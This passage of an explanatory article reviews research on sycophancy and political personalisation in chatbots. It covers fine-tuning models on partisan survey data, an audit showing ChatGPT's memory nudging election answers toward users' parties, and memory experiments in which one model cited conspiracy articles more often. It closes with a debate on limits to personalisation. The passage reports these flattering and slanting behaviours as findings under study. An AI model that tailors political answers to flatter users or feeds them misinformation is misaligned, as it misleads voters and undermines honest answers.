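As a side effect, supervised fine-tuning reduced hedging in all 52 models trained this way, typically by more than a point, whereas DPO left hedging close to its original level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO changed hedging less because it ties the model to its original version. The preference pairs may also explain the difference. Since the researchers had removed every reply that hedged, fine-tuning on the preferred replies taught the models to imitate a blunt style. In DPO the rejected replies were equally blunt, so bluntness did not distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones.

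### Flattery or moral judgement

Zhao and colleagues caution that a model with a higher validation score may have absorbed moral views from the survey answers and applied them to the dispute in the post, rather than learned to flatter. One poster had left work for five hours when his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The Democratic version of one model wrote that he was "not the bad guy" and suggested that the employer might have staffing problems. The Republican version pointed to workplace policies. The most similar question in the training data was whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and the most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans.

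In another post, a father had refused to let his daughter join an astronomy club. The Republican version of another model told him he was not in the wrong, but so coolly that it scored 1 out of 5 for validation. The Democratic version questioned his decision but called him a concerned and involved parent, and scored 3. Its reply was both warmer and more critical, so a greater readiness to agree with users would not explain the difference. However, the researchers picked these posts from the ten with the largest gaps, and similarity to a training question does not prove that the question caused the reply.

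The factual tests are also evidence against a general increase in flattery. The Democratic DPO models were more validating, yet they were less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. A developer who combined all seven measures into one score would miss such differences. Nine of the 52 DPO models would have seemed almost unchanged, even though each had shifted by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

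The researchers trained only one version of each model for each group and method, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. The party results are somewhat more credible because they were consistent across the four models. The researchers also propose training models on random groups of respondents. If models tuned on two random groups differed as much in validation as the Democratic and Republican ones, politics would not be the explanation.

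### What ChatGPT's memory changes

ChatGPT's memory changes the prompt x and leaves the tuned model π as it was. When a user asks a question, the system adds information it has kept from their past conversations. OpenAI gives the example of someone shopping for camera equipment, who doesn't need to describe their camera again. Raters still have an indirect effect, because their judgements help determine how the model responds to a prompt that contains clues about the user. If they tend to reward agreement, the model may learn to use those clues to agree with the user.

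The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton tested how memory affects ChatGPT's answers, using the accounts of 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension asked ChatGPT each question four times in each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The researchers asked participants about their politics but did not pass the replies to ChatGPT. One model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

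ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. The researchers therefore measured how much an answer given with memory differed from one given without it, and compared this with the difference between two answers given without memory. The first difference was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The Algorithms+Elections Project says its results are preliminary and the figures may change.

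The average shift towards the user's own party, 0.10 standard deviations, is only about 0.08 points. It could come from a tiny change in every answer, or from a change of one point in about one answer in twelve. Some individual changes were much larger. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the judges rated the answer without memory 0 and the answer with memory, which recommended the Democratic candidate, −3. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs, the rating was −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. This second change was towards the user's party but made the answer more balanced, so a shift towards the user is not always a shift away from neutrality.

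ChatGPT openly endorsed a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Both answers had used memory, but with only two endorsements, that would happen a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference. The Algorithms+Elections Project reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. It found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and attributes the slant to what the answers emphasised.

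The comparison may understate the full effect of personalisation, since a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. People who agree to install an extension that reads their ChatGPT answers may also differ from other users.

Because real memories vary from person to person, Hagar (2026) wrote the memories used in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* himself to isolate their effects. He asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the midterms, supplying the same ten search results each time a question was asked and either a memory of one or two sentences or no memory. He scored the political balance of an answer's first three sources by subtracting the number of left-leaning sources from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number cited. Without a memory, all six models leaned left on this score.

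A memory reading "The user identifies as a Republican" moved the score right by 0.125, equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of the answers. The same memory with "Democrat" moved it left by 0.035, which was not statistically significant. A memory that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, occupations with strong partisan leanings in the United States, had no significant effect either. So a stated party may affect models much more than a hint of one. That could explain why memory changed the sources in Hagar's experiment but not substantially in the Princeton audit, where ChatGPT often had to infer the user's politics, if it could.

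Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) support this explanation in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, they found that models reflected a user's viewpoint more, but only when they could infer it accurately. Memory profiles increased general agreement the most, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Hagar also tested a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited such articles. Claude could have cited some of these articles to correct them rather than endorse them. The memory mentioned both distrust and a theory, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

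### How far a chatbot should adapt to its user

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for letting models adapt to their users. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots whose default behaviour reflects a few developers and, typically, the feedback of fewer than 100 raters. The researchers call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They cite an early OpenAI system that described weddings mainly in Western terms. A personalised model could instead start from the user's own culture. It could also match a lesson to what a pupil already knows, or legal information to where the user lives.

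Personalisation could help political minorities in particular. When a developer pools everyone's judgements, a minority can lose on every question where it disagrees with the majority. If each user gets a suitable answer, nobody has to be outvoted. Tuning one model for each group works less well, since a pro-choice Republican would still get the most common Republican answer on abortion.

The main objection to personalisation is that people who hear mostly what they already believe may become more confident in their mistakes and less able to understand their opponents. Kirk and colleagues warn that these effects on individuals could together make society more polarised. A defender of personalisation can reply that a model may adapt to someone's background and still present several points of view, and that some users want this. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer found that both Democrats and Republicans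 liked neutral answers best, which supports this reply. Personalisation that followed such preferences would make political answers more balanced. But memory moved ChatGPT's answers towards the user's party, so a developer can't assume that personalisation will produce balance on its own.

Supporters also cite autonomy, since users who control a chatbot's behaviour no longer have to accept the company's choices. This argument is strongest when people say what they want. Kirk and colleagues distinguish such requests from inferences that a system draws from conversations, which can amount to profiling. A user who asks for conservative arguments has chosen to receive them, but she has made no such choice if the chatbot infers that she is conservative and changes its emphasis without telling her.

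OpenAI lets users correct ChatGPT's memory or switch it off, and ChatGPT may list the personal information it used below an answer. But the memory summary does not necessarily include everything that ChatGPT can draw on. A user who reads only the personalised answer also can't see what a different answer would have emphasised. To find out, she would have to turn memory off and ask again several times, as the Princeton researchers did.

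Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control over personalisation. The law would forbid some content outright, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company would set its own limits, and users could adapt the model as they liked within those limits.

This leaves companies with most of the power over a model's politics. The researchers acknowledge that one company might let users align a model with the far left or far right, while another might permit only centrist positions. People with unusual but lawful opinions would then depend on a company's tolerance, which is close to the problem personalisation was supposed to solve. Competition would help if they could easily switch chatbots, but it could also sort users by party, and separately trained chatbots might diverge.

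The researchers also compare how several political philosophers might justify limits on personalisation. John Stuart Mill's harm principle would allow people to personalise a model as long as they harmed nobody else. Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas put more weight on the community, so they would want personal choices to serve the common good as well. For political answers, the disagreement is largely about whether polarisation counts as harm to others. One slanted answer does little harm to one voter, but even small shifts could reach many voters. Surveys cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information at between 8% and 40%, depending on the wording. Nobody has yet shown that shifts of the size found in ChatGPT change votes or make people more hostile to the other party.

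A developer might try to allow personalisation of style and practical knowledge but restrict it on political values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) separate these kinds of adaptation in *Personalisation within bounds*. They suggest, for example, that a company could require its model to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis, whatever the user's preferences. Users could still ask for the best case for one side under such a rule.

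The experiments suggest that this boundary would be hard to enforce. Zhao and colleagues found that tuning on survey opinions also changed how warmly models treated people in personal disputes. An answer can also include every required viewpoint and still favour one through emphasis. A company would need to ask its chatbot the same political questions from accounts with different memories and compare the facts, arguments and sources in the answers. It could then allow differences in length or vocabulary but treat the omission of one side's main argument as a fault.
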